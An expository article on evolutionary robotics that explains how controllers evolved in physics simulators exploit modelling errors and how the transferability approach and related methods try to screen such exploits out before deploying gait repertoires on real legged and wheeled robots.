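# Screening out simulator-exploiting controllers when evolved repertoires are moved to real robots

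## Simulators, controller repertoires and the reality gap

Evolutionary robotics uses algorithms modelled on natural selection to design robots or, most often, their controllers. A controller is a program, or just a list of parameters, that drives the robot's motors. The algorithm starts with random controllers, tests each one and gives it a score, called its fitness. For a walking robot, the fitness might be the distance covered in ten seconds. The algorithm then copies the better controllers with small random changes and tests the copies. After enough rounds, the robot can walk without anyone having specified how it should move.

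Some of these algorithms return a repertoire instead of a single best controller. A repertoire is a collection of controllers that each produce a different behaviour, stored with their simulated outcomes. It can hold hundreds or thousands of ways to walk.

Nearly all testing happens in a simulator, and no simulator is completely accurate. The reality gap is the difference between what a controller does in simulation and what it does on the physical robot. Part of that gap comes from simulator exploits, which are controllers whose high simulated scores depend on errors in the simulated physics. Using a repertoire on a real robot requires screening these out, preferably without testing thousands of controllers one at a time.

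### Why researchers evolve controllers in simulation

The main reason to evolve controllers in simulation is time. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment in which a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, evolved obstacle avoidance on the real machine. The 100 generations took 39 minutes each, or 65 hours in total. A person or a machine also has to return the robot to its starting point for every trial, keep it powered, and repair it when random movements break it. Jakobi's own task, a simple test of memory in a maze, would have needed more than 17 months of continuous robot time, but a 1990s workstation simulated it in about four hours.

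Repertoires need far more trials than that. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built one for a six-legged robot from 40 million simulated trials, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer. One trial on the physical robot took about eight seconds, so 40 million would have taken about ten years without a break, and the robot would have worn out long before then.

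### What a physics engine gets wrong

For legged robots, the simulator is usually a rigid-body physics engine, software that treats the robot as a set of stiff parts connected by joints. In each short time step, the engine adds up the forces on every part, works out new speeds and positions, and then checks whether any part overlaps another part or the ground. If a foot ends up slightly below the floor, the engine applies a force that pushes it out. Friction is usually modelled with a single coefficient, which limits the sideways force in proportion to how hard the two surfaces press together. A real foot bends, sticks and slides on the floor in ways that one coefficient does not capture.

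Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, attribute much of the gap on their four-legged robot to contact models that are too coarse to reproduce slippage. They argue that any gait that relies on complicated contacts will therefore differ between simulator and robot. They evolved controllers in simulation ten times and tested the best one from each run on the robot. On average, these controllers covered 1294 mm in the simulator and 411 mm in reality. The distances on the robot varied widely, with a standard deviation of 425 mm. The gap can also make methods hard to rank. IRIDIA, a research laboratory in Brussels, reported in a press release that most of the popular methods for evolving neural-network controllers did well in simulation, but that on real robots all gave unsatisfactory results and the differences between them practically vanished.

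Selection makes ordinary modelling errors matter more than they would if the algorithm encountered them only by chance. The algorithm is guided only by the score, and it makes millions of attempts. If an error anywhere in the engine raises the score, some controller will sooner or later trigger it, and selection will then favour that controller's descendants. Mouret and colleagues note that most engineers know the limits of their tools and avoid badly modelled effects, whereas nothing leads an optimisation algorithm to avoid them when they raise the score. They give the example of simulated robots that hit the ground and jump unrealistically high.

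They do not say what causes the jumps, but the cause of a similar behaviour is known. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand anecdotes from researchers, including one about soft-bodied creatures that Nick Cheney and his co-workers evolved in simulation. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for creatures made of fewer cells, and the creatures evolved to have only a few cells. During a long step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator registered a collision, and the corrective force then threw them upwards. The energy added by this error let the creatures vibrate quickly across the floor. Cheney's team had to increase the damping at the ground, set a minimum body size and change how the simulator chose its time step.

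Other exploits use other parts of the engine. When Karl Sims evolved virtual swimmers in the 1990s, some twitched small body parts very quickly. His simulator used a simple method to calculate motion between time steps, and during such fast movements its errors added up and propelled the creatures through the water. In *20 Years of Reality Gap*, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) report that simulated robots commonly "explode", meaning that their joints come apart, which lets the main body travel at high speed.

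Some absurd winners exploit a flaw in the score rather than an error in the simulator. Sims also rewarded land creatures for their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. The physics of the fall was correct, and a real tower would fall in the same way, so a method that looks for disagreement between simulator and robot would not detect the problem.

### Three causes of a failed transfer

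A transfer is one trial in which the physical robot runs a controller found in simulation. Suppose the simulator predicted that the robot would travel 1.2 metres, but it travelled only 0.3. A simulator exploit would explain the difference, but so would at least two other causes.

A controller may fail on the real robot because its gait is unstable. Mouret and colleagues point out that dynamic gaits, in which the robot spends much of its time off balance, are harder to simulate than steady ones, because small inaccuracies have larger effects on an unstable system. A tiny error in where a foot lands can determine whether the robot stays up, even if the controller exploits no bug in the physics engine.

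A controller may also fail because the robot has changed. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) show a hexapod with two legs torn off, with one leg broken and with two motors unpowered, and in each case ordinary hexapod gaits no longer work. Cully and colleagues found that a standard hand-designed gait walked at 0.24 metres per second on their intact hexapod, but at only 0.03 to 0.05 metres per second when one leg was shortened, unpowered or missing, or when two legs were missing. That gait did not come from a simulator, so a simulator exploit cannot explain the drop.

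All of these produce the same observation, a real result that differs from the predicted one, and their effects add up. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis note that in the damage experiments the simulator modelled an intact robot, so the mismatch combined the simulator's own errors with the effect of the missing legs.

The cause of a failed transfer matters a good deal for a claim to have detected exploits, but hardly at all to someone who only wants the robot to walk again, since any working controller will do. An exploit should be removed permanently, and it points to something in the simulator's engine that needs repair. An unstable gait may succeed on the next attempt, and a controller that failed because the robot was damaged will work again once the robot is mended. Extra trials could help to separate these cases. Repeating the same transfer should give scattered results for an unstable gait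 and consistently poor ones for many exploits, and running a gait known to work on the intact robot should reveal damage. These checks are not decisive, since an exploit can also be unstable, and they use up scarce robot time. It is therefore worth asking whether each screening method can distinguish the causes or only detects a mismatch between simulation and reality.

### Repertoires and MAP-Elites

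To store controllers by what they do, an algorithm needs a behaviour descriptor, which is a few numbers that summarise a controller's behaviour. Cully and colleagues used six numbers for their hexapod, one for the share of time each foot spends on the ground. They rounded each number to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives 15,625 possible combinations, or cells.

The algorithm that fills the cells is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in full. It begins with a batch of random controllers (400 for the hexapod) and then repeats one step. On the hexapod the step goes as follows:

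1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its controller.
2. Change the copy at random. The hexapod's controller has 36 parameters, and each has a 5% chance of taking a new value.
3. Simulate the copy for five seconds. Record how far it went forward, which is its performance, and its six foot-contact numbers.
4. Go to the cell that matches those six numbers. If the cell is empty, store the new controller there. If it is full, keep whichever controller went further and discard the other.

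After 40 million rounds, the hexapod's repertoire held about 13,000 gaits. The method is still in use. *Automating damage recovery in a legged robot* (2025) describes hexapod gaits that were evolved with MAP-Elites and then optimised further while the robot was running.

Exploits cause trouble in the last step, which compares only simulated performance. For example, one gait might cover 1.2 metres both in the simulator and on the robot, while another with the same foot contacts gains speed from a contact error and covers 1.6 metres in the simulator. MAP-Elites would store the second and delete the first. If a robot trial later exposed the exploit, removing that gait would leave the cell empty. Cully and colleagues note that keeping more than one controller per cell could help, but they kept one to save computation.

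An exploit can also spread through the repertoire, because every stored controller is equally likely to become a parent and its altered copies may win other cells. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the winners in different cells have much in common and are probably concentrated in a small part of the parameter space. They wanted to speed up the search and did not study exploits. But if the winners share a trick that works only in simulation, a single flaw in the simulator could account for a whole region of the repertoire.

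The simulator also determines each gait's descriptor. A gait stored as never using the middle left leg may drag that foot along a real floor, which means the gait is in the wrong cell regardless of its speed.

A repertoire does, however, have an advantage over a single optimised controller, which leaves the experimenter with nothing else to try if it turns out to exploit the simulator. If one cell in a repertoire of 13,000 holds an exploit, other cells may still hold controllers that work on the real robot.

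The hexapod repertoire also produced the best-known example of a gait that looks like cheating but perhaps is not. One of its cells represents walking with all six feet always off the ground, and the team had assumed that nothing could fill it. Lehman and colleagues report that MAP-Elites filled it with a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. The gait fits the descriptor because the simulator counted only foot contact and ignored the first few tenths of a second, when the robot was still turning over. Nothing in the description breaks a law of mechanics, and Lehman and colleagues class the gait among unexpected but valid solutions.

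However, they do not report a trial on a physical hexapod, and they caption the picture of the gait as a "simulated robot". Splinter's press account, *Scientists maimed robots — but it was for a good cause*, reads as though a real machine had walked this way, but the reporter does not say so outright. The physical hexapod of Cully and colleagues has a depth camera on top of its body, which would be underneath if the robot were on its back. A person who sorts controllers by eye might well reject this physically plausible gait, and might keep an ordinary-looking walk that gets a fifth of its speed from inaccurately simulated friction.

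### Earlier remedies

Evolving controllers directly on the robot prevents simulator exploits because there is no simulator, but it is slow. The Khepera experiment took 65 hours to evolve one simple behaviour. The resulting controller also may not work elsewhere. Lehman and colleagues recount how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip until, after 5,000 generations, it could tell two signals apart perfectly. The circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that one chip.

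The obvious alternative is to build a better simulator. Mouret and colleagues accept that this helps up to a point, but detailed simulators are slow (a fluid simulation can run slower than real time) and even the best are inexact. Some researchers let an algorithm correct the simulator using robot data, but Mouret and colleagues doubt that such an algorithm would ever discover, for example, a good model of fluid dynamics inside a rigid-body engine. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report that their group tried three engines, ODE, Bullet and Dart, and that none notably improved accuracy. Patching errors one by one fixes only those that somebody has noticed. In another anecdote that Lehman and colleagues collected, physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got a solution with every atom at the same point in space. They patched their model, the next solution violated a different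 physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

Jakobi proposed to leave the simulator crude and make its errors useless to the controller. In his minimal simulation, the designer first lists the interactions between robot and world that the task needs, the "base set", and models those roughly. The rest of the simulation has no basis in reality, and the designer varies it widely at random from one trial to the next, so that a controller that depends on it scores badly on average. The designer also varies the base set slightly, so that the controller has to tolerate modest errors. The variation has to happen between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and his colleagues had added a constant level of extra noise, and controllers evolved that used the noise and then failed on the robot.

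Jakobi tested the idea on a Khepera that had to pass a light on one side of a corridor, remember which side, and turn that way at a T-junction. His simulation contained no T-junction. The robot travelled along one corridor and then reappeared in the middle of another, turned through 90 degrees. This put a solid wall behind it where the real maze has an opening, so Jakobi made the sensors facing that stretch of wall return high, low or random values, differently in each trial. On the real robot, one evolved network turned correctly in all 60 trials, in corridors of three widths. The result is strong, but it covers only one network on a small wheeled robot. For legged robots, Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to vary and how. Jakobi himself says the most difficult part is identifying the filler, meaning the parts of the simulation that do not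 correspond to reality. Exploits make this harder, because the designer usually does not know about the flaw in advance. Domain randomisation, which tests or trains a controller under many varied simulated conditions, faces the same problem.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis look back over two decades of such attempts and explain why their own group stopped trying to make the simulator more accurate. One line of the group's work, the transferability approach, uses a few robot trials to learn where the simulator can be trusted. Another builds the repertoire in simulation and then searches it through trials on the robot. They think it is easier to learn a simulator's limits than to correct them, partly because many cheating behaviours, such as exploding robots and impossible jumps, are easy to dismiss. This reason applies less clearly to a gait that gains a little from wrong friction. They would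 also like future simulators to report a confidence with every score, for example by running the same controller many times with slightly different friction. They expect low confidence for highly dynamic gaits and for gaits that depend heavily on the friction coefficient. Confidence would therefore be low for unstable gaits as well as exploits, and it would not account for a broken leg on the robot.

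## How the transferability approach scores a controller

The transferability approach uses a handful of robot trials to estimate how far each controller's simulated score can be trusted. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010) introduced the method on a four-legged walking robot in *Crossing the reality gap in evolutionary robotics by promoting transferable controllers*, and a longer journal article followed in 2013. They hypothesized that the controllers that score best in simulation often fail to transfer because they rely on badly simulated effects, so efficiency in simulation conflicts with transferability. The algorithm therefore needs the trust estimate as well as the simulated score.

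Evolution runs in a simulator that stays fixed, and the experimenter periodically runs one controller from the current population on the robot. Comparing the real run with the simulated one gives the simulation-to-reality disparity, a number that measures the mismatch between them. A surrogate model, which is a fast statistical model fitted to these few measurements, then predicts the disparity of every controller that the robot has not run. In one experiment on the four-legged robot, Mouret and colleagues evolved a population of 40 controllers for 200 generations and transferred one to the robot every 20 generations. This gave about ten robot trials for roughly 8,000 simulated ones.

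### Measuring disparity on the robot

Mouret and colleagues tracked the real robot with a motion-capture system and compared its path with the simulated path. For each point in time, they took the distance between the robot's simulated and real positions and squared it, then added up the squares. With a normalising factor, the disparity of a controller c is

D(c) = (1/Z) × Σₜ ‖p_sim(t) − p_real(t)‖²

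where p_sim(t) and p_real(t) are the two positions at time t. Z puts trials on a common scale, and could be as simple as the number of points recorded. Because of the squaring, one large departure from the predicted path counts for more than several small ones.

Suppose the simulator puts a robot at 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 metres at four successive moments, while the real robot reaches only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The differences are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and their squares add up to 1.26. Dividing by Z, which is four here, gives a disparity of about 0.32, where zero would be a perfect match.

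Other possible measures include the difference in distance covered, joint angles or foot contacts. Mouret and colleagues note that the best one depends heavily on the task and the simulator. The choice also determines what counts as a failure. If the real robot covers the full 1.2 metres but at a right angle to the predicted direction, a measure based on distance covered gives a disparity of zero. The path-based measure gives 1.12, over three times the disparity for the robot that hardly moved.

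In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) applied the approach to a damaged hexapod and used a simpler measure of disparity, the absolute difference between predicted and actual forward distance. The robot estimated its own progress with a depth camera during three-second trials. This is convenient for a robot working outside a laboratory, but the two distances can match by accident. A simulated gait might bounce forward because of a contact error while the real robot shuffles the same distance. The disparity would be zero and the exploit would go undetected, though this wouldn't matter if the only goal were to make the robot walk.

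A high disparity can come from a simulator exploit, an unstable gait or damage to the robot, and the score does not distinguish between them, whichever measure the experimenter picks. Koos and Cully's team used this to work around damage. Their robot carried a simulation of its intact body, so gaits that relied on a broken leg behaved differently on the robot and got high disparities. The search then moved away from those gaits without anyone diagnosing the damage. But the same property makes exploits harder to detect. Running each chosen controller only once makes this worse, because an unstable gait that happens to stay upright will get a misleadingly low disparity.

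### Predicting disparity for untested controllers

Mouret and colleagues define a transferability function that takes a description of any controller in the search space and returns a score for how well the simulation matches reality for that controller. Computing it exactly would mean running every controller on the robot, so the surrogate model approximates it.

A controller can be described by its parameters or by its behaviour in simulation. The relationship between parameters and behaviour is often complicated, and some controllers, such as neural networks, are awkward to feed into a statistical model. Describing behaviour requires no extra simulation because the simulator has already run the controller. For the four-legged robot, Mouret and colleagues used three behaviour descriptors: the distance the robot covered, the average height of its centre and its final heading.

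The behavioural distance d between two controllers is the distance between their sets of descriptors, with each set treated as a point in space. The descriptors need comparable scales, or whichever has the largest numbers will dominate the distance. A small d means that the two controllers do nearly the same thing in the simulator.

To predict a disparity from these distances, Mouret and colleagues chose inverse distance weighting, a method they describe as simple and efficient enough. The estimate for an untested controller c is a weighted average of the disparities measured for the tested controllers cᵢ:

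D(c) = [Σᵢ D(cᵢ) / d(cᵢ, c)²] ÷ [Σᵢ 1 / d(cᵢ, c)²]

Each tested controller's weight is one divided by the square of its distance from c, so a controller at half the distance has four times the weight. If c has the same descriptors as a tested controller, the estimate is the disparity measured for that controller.

Suppose two tested controllers transferred well, with disparities of 0.1 and 0.2, and a third, an exploit, had a disparity of 5.0. Candidate A behaves much like the first two, and candidate B much like the exploit.

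| Tested controller | Measured disparity | Distance to A | Weight for A | Distance to B | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 25 | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 3 (exploit) | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 | 100 |

For A, the weighted disparities add up to 10 + 5 + 20 = 35 and the weights to 129, so the estimate is about 0.27. For B, the sums are 501.65 and 110.25, so the estimate is about 4.55. The surrogate has separated the two candidates without either being run on the robot.

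Suppose the experimenter never tested controller 3. A's estimate falls to 0.12 and B's to 0.16. Every possible candidate now gets an estimate between 0.1 and 0.2, because a weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the values being averaged. A new kind of exploit would therefore pass, however strange its behaviour. The estimate also doesn't show how far a candidate is from the tested controllers. As a candidate moves further from all of them, its estimate approaches their plain average, which is 0.15 without controller 3 and 1.77 with it. Whether unfamiliar behaviour looks safe or suspicious therefore depends on which controllers the experimenter tested.

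One bad result also affects candidates that are not very similar to it. The exploit has only 3% of the total weight for A, but it raises A's estimate from 0.12 to 0.27.

The descriptors also limit what the surrogate can distinguish. Two gaits could cover the same distance at the same height and heading, one by ordinary walking and the other by exploiting the simulator's incorrect friction. The surrogate would give both the same estimate, however many trials it learned from. For the hexapod, Koos and Cully's team used a much more detailed description that recorded which of the six feet touched the ground at every time step. Because this gave them so many inputs, they replaced inverse distance weighting with a support vector machine, a standard method for fitting a model to data. Their version predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. Such a model can predict disparities larger than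 any it has seen, but it has no sound basis for doing so if none of the tested controllers exploits the simulator.

### Choosing what to test and what to keep

The evolutionary algorithm now has two scores for each controller, simulated fitness and estimated disparity. The full method adds a third, behavioural diversity, which rewards a controller for behaving differently from others. Its only purpose is to help the search by keeping the population from settling too early on variations of one gait. For the hexapod, Koos and Cully's team measured diversity as the average distance between a controller's 24 control parameters and those of the rest of the population. They report that measures based on behaviour gave similar results in preliminary experiments.

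The algorithm compares controllers by Pareto dominance. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. This avoids adding the scores together, which would require someone to decide how many centimetres of walking a given amount of disparity is worth. For example, candidate A walks 1.2 metres in simulation with an estimated disparity of 0.27, and candidate C walks 1.1 metres with 0.40. A dominates C because it walks further and has lower disparity. Candidate B walks 1.6 metres with a disparity of 4.55, so neither A nor B dominates the other. When the run ends, the algorithm discards the diversity scores and returns the controllers that no other controller dominates on fitness and transferability.

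To choose the final controller, Mouret and colleagues take the one with the best simulated fitness among those whose transferability passes a threshold set by the user. If the threshold allows disparities up to 1.0, only A passes, so it is chosen. But if controller 3 had never been tested on the robot, A and B would both pass easily, and B would be chosen for its higher fitness of 1.6 metres, even though it exploits the simulator.

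The choice of which controllers to test therefore matters. Mouret and colleagues preferred to make a few transfers at the start and the rest during the search, though they also considered the simpler option of making them all beforehand. The population moves towards high fitness during the search, so later trials go to controllers that might be used. At each transfer, they tested the controller that differed most from the rest of the population. This suits a search for new kinds of exploit, since B would stand out from a population of ordinary walkers, but it can also waste trials on odd gaits that nobody would want.

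For the hexapod, Koos and Cully's team picked a controller at random every 40 generations, for 25 trials in total. They describe this rule as simple and unbiased and say that the alternatives they tried gave no significant improvement. A random choice is likely to miss rare kinds of controller. If five of the 100 controllers in the population shared an exploit, each trial would have a 5% chance of testing one of them. If that share stayed constant, 25 trials would miss the exploit about 28% of the time, and ten trials about 60% of the time. In practice the share would probably grow because the exploit scores well, making later trials more likely to find it.

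Periodic testing can also miss an exploit that evolves after the last transfer, since it may be unlike anything the robot has run. The hexapod procedure therefore ends with a robot trial of the best controller that passes the threshold. The final choice is whichever controller performed best on the robot out of all those transferred, so if the last trial exposes an exploit, the experimenter can fall back on an earlier controller with a known real result. This takes one trial and protects the final choice, but not the rest of the population.

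### Why predict disparity rather than fitness

Surrogate models more commonly predict fitness. The experimenter runs a few controllers on the robot and fits a model that predicts how far any other controller would walk. Mouret and colleagues give two reasons for predicting disparity instead.

They expect a fitness model built from a few trials to be wrong in places, so that optimising against it would create its own reality gap. They also think fitness is harder to learn than where an existing simulator fails. A model that predicts walking distance from a controller's parameters has to replace a simulator, and it is unlikely to learn the mechanics of jointed bodies from a few recorded runs. A simple rule may be enough to recognise where a simulator fails. If fast, high-frequency gaits never transfer, a limit on frequency identifies them. A limit on body height would identify robots that jump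 impossibly high. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis add that a simulator may leave out some effects entirely, such as aerodynamics. About twenty robot trials are too few to build a model of airflow, but they might be enough to show which behaviours transfer badly because the simulator omits it.

The argument about difficulty is convincing for exploits that show up clearly in the descriptors, but less so for subtle ones. Mouret and colleagues partly acknowledge this, saying that the ease of prediction depends on the inputs. On the four-legged robot, the controllers they found with fitness models did worse in reality than those they found with the transferability approach, but the controllers had only two parameters.

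Their other argument also applies to their own method. A disparity model built from ten trials will be wrong in places too, and the algorithm will favour controllers whose disparity the model underestimates, just as it favours those whose fitness the simulator overestimates. These errors do less harm than errors in a fitness model, where any overestimate can produce a bad winner. The simulator still supplies the fitness here, so a bad winner requires the simulator to overestimate a controller's fitness and the disparity model to miss the error. Finding out how often both happen takes many more trials than a robot can provide, which is one reason to run such experiments with a second simulator in place of the robot.

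### What the method assumes about the simulator

The approach needs the simulator to be accurate for at least some controllers. Mouret and colleagues call this their fundamental hypothesis and claim it only for "many physical systems". They support it mainly by noting that physicists have studied the motion of rigid bodies since the seventeenth century, so engineers can predict a good deal about machines made of stiff parts.

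The simulator must be accurate for at least some controllers worth using. A robot that stands still is very easy to simulate, so its disparity is close to zero, but so is its fitness. If the simulator were accurate only for standing still, the method would return only controllers that do nothing and controllers that fail on the real robot. The experimenter could see this if the trials had included some of the failures, because every controller with a low estimated disparity would also have a low fitness.

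Both assumptions hold for the four-legged robot. Mouret and colleagues ran controllers from across the whole search space in simulation and on the robot, and found many that covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. Few robots allow such a check. It was practical here because each controller had only two parameters.

Koos and Cully's team argued that the damaged hexapod has several possible gaits that should look much the same in the simulation and on the robot, such as holding a broken leg in the air, walking on its "knees" or moving in something close to a crawl. This argument only applies when there is more than one way to do the task. The team suggests that a robot arm with one jammed joint could still reach its target if it has joints to spare. An arm without spare joints might have no transferable solution.

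The assumptions are less safe for machines whose movement is hard to simulate. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020), a review, describes work on a flapping robot, whose dynamics are notoriously difficult to model. Researchers measured the disparity between simulation and reality across the space of designs. These measurements show where the simulator fails, but they do not make it accurate elsewhere. The review concludes that model accuracy still limits what the design process can find. *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018) accepts that steering the search towards well-simulated behaviour might let a subset of solutions transfer directly, but describes transfer as challenging, especially as robots move into more complex environments.

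### Good controllers that the method rejects

Even with a perfect surrogate, there are two cases in which the method would reject some controllers that work well on the robot, because it selects for agreement between simulation and reality as well as for performance.

In one case, the controller works on the robot but scores badly in simulation, perhaps because its gait depends on a foot that grips the real floor better than the simulated one. The algorithm drops the controller for its low fitness, most likely before anyone has tried it on the robot. If someone does try it, doing better than predicted lowers its transferability score. If the simulator predicts 0.5 metres and the robot covers 1.1, the absolute difference is 0.6 metres, the same as if the simulator had predicted 1.1 and the robot had covered 0.5.

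In the other case, the controller does well both in simulation and on the real robot, but in different ways. An example is the robot that covered the full 1.2 metres at a right angle to the predicted path. If the task is only to cover ground, this controller performs as well as the simulator predicted, but the path-based measure gives it a high disparity and the threshold removes it. Comparing distances instead would keep this controller, but would also miss some exploits.

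Mouret and colleagues accept these losses. They want a controller that works well in both simulation and reality, and they see no reason to expect the best controllers in simulation to be the best in reality. They think the best controllers in reality will be finely tuned rather than simple and robust. They note that on the four-legged robot the method found neither the best simulated gait nor the best real one, each of which covered about 1,500 mm. Koos and Cully's team likewise expected slightly less efficient gaits in exchange for a quick recovery from damage.

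That is a good answer when the robot needs only one gait, since a slower walk that works is better than a faster one that does not. It is less satisfactory for a repertoire, which is meant to hold many different behaviours. If the approach wrongly rejects the only gait that turns the robot sharply to the left, the robot loses that turn, and a good gait for walking straight ahead does not replace it. Cully and Mouret later made the transferability approach part of their method for evolving a repertoire, in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013).

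## Evidence from running the same controllers in simulation and on robots

Mouret and colleagues ran trials across the four-legged robot's whole search space, so their results show where the robot behaves differently from the simulation, regardless of which controllers a search algorithm would have picked. Studies of more complicated robots have to rely on the few controllers that a search returns.

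### Mapping the four-legged robot

The robot has eight motors, two in each leg, and the controller swings each of them back and forth in a sine wave. The first of its two parameters sets the angle around which the motors swing. This angle is offset in opposite directions for the two diagonal pairs of legs. The second parameter sets the width of the swing. Each lower motor runs a quarter of a cycle behind the upper motor of the same leg. Both parameters range from 0 to 1, so every possible gait is a point on a square.

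Mouret and colleagues ran 5,500 ten-second trials on the robot, more than 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in the simulator. They interpolated the rest of the real map from the trials. Plotting the distance covered as height gives a simulated landscape and a real one. As far as they knew, nobody had drawn such a pair for a real robot before.

The simulated landscape has four main peaks. The real one is noisier but simpler, and seems to have only one important peak. The high areas of the two maps overlap only in a small zone around one of the simulated peaks, so a search that climbs any of the other three finds a gait that works much less well on the robot. The maps differ most obviously in one corner of the square, where the simulated robot travels far and the real one does very badly.

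Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, who report the full set of experiments in their 2013 journal article, attribute the exploits to slippage and unstable leg contacts. A gait might gain ground in the simulator by pushing off with a foot that would slide on the real floor. This explanation is plausible, but the landscapes only show where simulated and real results differ. Changing the simulated friction to see whether a false peak moved or disappeared would test it more directly. Some gaits in the bad corner may also be unstable without exploiting the simulator. An unstable gait would cover a different distance each time, which could explain the noise in the real landscape, but measurement errors would produce noise as well.

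The map supports one of the surrogate model's assumptions, that similar controllers fail in similar ways. The worst failures sit together in one corner, so a single robot trial there tells us about many neighbouring gaits. If they were scattered across the square, ten trials would be of little use. Mouret and colleagues also drew the map of disparity twice, once from the difference in distance covered and once from the difference between the paths. Both versions show the bad corner as untransferable and much of the other high-scoring area as transferable, so the choice of measure had little effect on the main pattern here.

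This is an easy case, however, because the controller has only two parameters and both change the gait gradually. Failures are more likely to fall in one well-defined region than they would with a neural network or a controller with dozens of parameters.

### How often a search ends on an exploit

The journal article also compares several search methods on this robot, with ten runs of each. One optimised only simulated distance. Another added the diversity objective that the transferability approach also uses. This second method is a useful comparison because it promotes diversity but uses no information from the robot.

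| Method | Mean distance in simulation | Mean distance on the robot | Share of distance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 1294 mm | 411 mm | 32% |
| Simulation only, with diversity | 1379 mm | 385 mm | 28% |
| Transferability approach, about 11 transfers | 906 mm | 848 mm | 94% |

Controllers produced with the transferability approach travelled 388 mm less in simulation than those produced with simulation alone, but 437 mm farther in reality. Its designers expected this trade-off.

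The simulation-only average is a little misleading because it probably doesn't describe a typical run. Three of the ten controllers transferred. If those three had covered 1,000 mm each, the other seven would have averaged about 160 mm, and the standard deviation would have been around 400 mm, close to the measured 425 mm. So most controllers probably either walked fairly well or hardly walked at all, rather than walking at a third of the predicted speed.

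Adding diversity raised the simulated average by 85 mm, but none of the ten controllers transferred. One possible reason is that a more thorough search finds the simulator's errors more reliably, because it is more likely to reach the highest simulated peak, which may not exist on the robot. But with only ten runs of each method, chance could easily produce a difference between three successes and none, so this explanation is tentative.

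Later accounts often give a more flattering result. In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, Cully and Mouret report that the approach produced a gait that covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality, compared with 1.29 and 0.41 metres for simulation only. The first pair of figures describes a best individual, while the second pair gives averages over ten runs. This mixed comparison makes the approach look 2.7 times better on the robot. When averages are compared, it was about twice as good.

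### Other ways to spend the robot trials

Mouret and colleagues also tried other ways of using ten or twenty robot trials. In one treatment, they evolved gaits directly on the robot, with a population of four controllers over five generations, or 20 trials in total. In another, they took the winner of a simulation-only search and tuned it on the robot with ten steps of local search, which means making small changes and following those that help. They also tried surrogate models of fitness.

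Local search significantly improved the transferred gaits, but they remained much worse than those from the transferability approach. The landscapes suggest that this may be because a gait on a false peak can be far from the one real peak, with a large area between them where the robot barely moves whatever the parameters are. Ten small steps are unlikely to cross that area. The fitness models did better than simulation alone, but not significantly better than evolving directly on the robot.

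The comparison with direct evolution is less clear. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux found only a weak advantage for the transferability approach, with a p-value below 0.1, so if the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance in up to one experiment in ten. Mouret and colleagues report that the approach obtained the best distance on the robot, with a p-value of at most 0.006. They may have used a different test or different runs. Their description of the search implies 8,000 simulated evaluations, while Cully and Mouret give 200,000 for the run that led to the 1.09-metre gait, so the published numbers probably do not all come from the same set of experiments. The advantage over direct evolution seems likely but unproven. The approach used about half as many robot trials, which counts in its favour, but a search with two parameters is about as easy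 as direct evolution can get.

An experimenter could also use ten robot trials by running the simulation-only search ten times, testing each winner once on the robot and keeping the best. The simulation-only experiment effectively did this and found three controllers that transferred, whereas a single run of the transferability approach used about 11 trials to find one good gait. Repeating the simulation-only search may therefore be nearly as good as predicting disparity for someone who needs only one gait for this particular robot.

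Ten restarts take ten times as much simulation time, and their success depends on a fairly high rate of lucky transfers. If only one search in a hundred ended on a gait that transferred, ten restarts would find one less than 10% of the time. Restarting is also a poor way to fill a repertoire, because each of several hundred behaviours needs its own working controller. The comparison with restarting still matters for judging the surrogate model, because a method that gets several attempts on the robot should do better than a method that gets one, even if the surrogate's predictions are useless.

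### A wheeled robot in a T-maze

The same problem affects the journal article's other experiment, which has the most impressive headline result. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux used an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in a task inspired by Jakobi's T-maze. The controller was a neural network that turned sensor readings into motor commands, and evolution set its connection strengths. They compared evolution in simulation only, a method based on Jakobi's idea of varying the unreliable parts of the simulation, and the transferability approach. They also tested the best controllers in varied simulations.

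| Method | Runs that succeeded on the robot | Varied simulations solved by the best controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 3 of 10 | 27% |
| Noise-based method | 3 of 10 | 83% |
| Transferability approach, about 6 transfers | 10 of 10 | 19% |

The difference between three successes and ten is unlikely to be luck, since a gap this large would appear in about 0.3% of experiments if both methods had the same chance of success in each run. But their chances differed because the methods allowed different numbers of attempts. A simulation-only run produced one controller to try on the robot, while a run of the transferability approach could test one controller after another, stopping when one worked.

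Suppose someone repeats the simulation-only search and tests each winner until one succeeds. Three of ten winners worked, so assume each try has a 30% chance of success. Six independent tries would all fail about 12% of the time (0.7⁶), which gives a series of six about an 88% chance of at least one success. Ten such series would all succeed about 29% of the time, so a result of ten out of ten is quite compatible with simple repetition.

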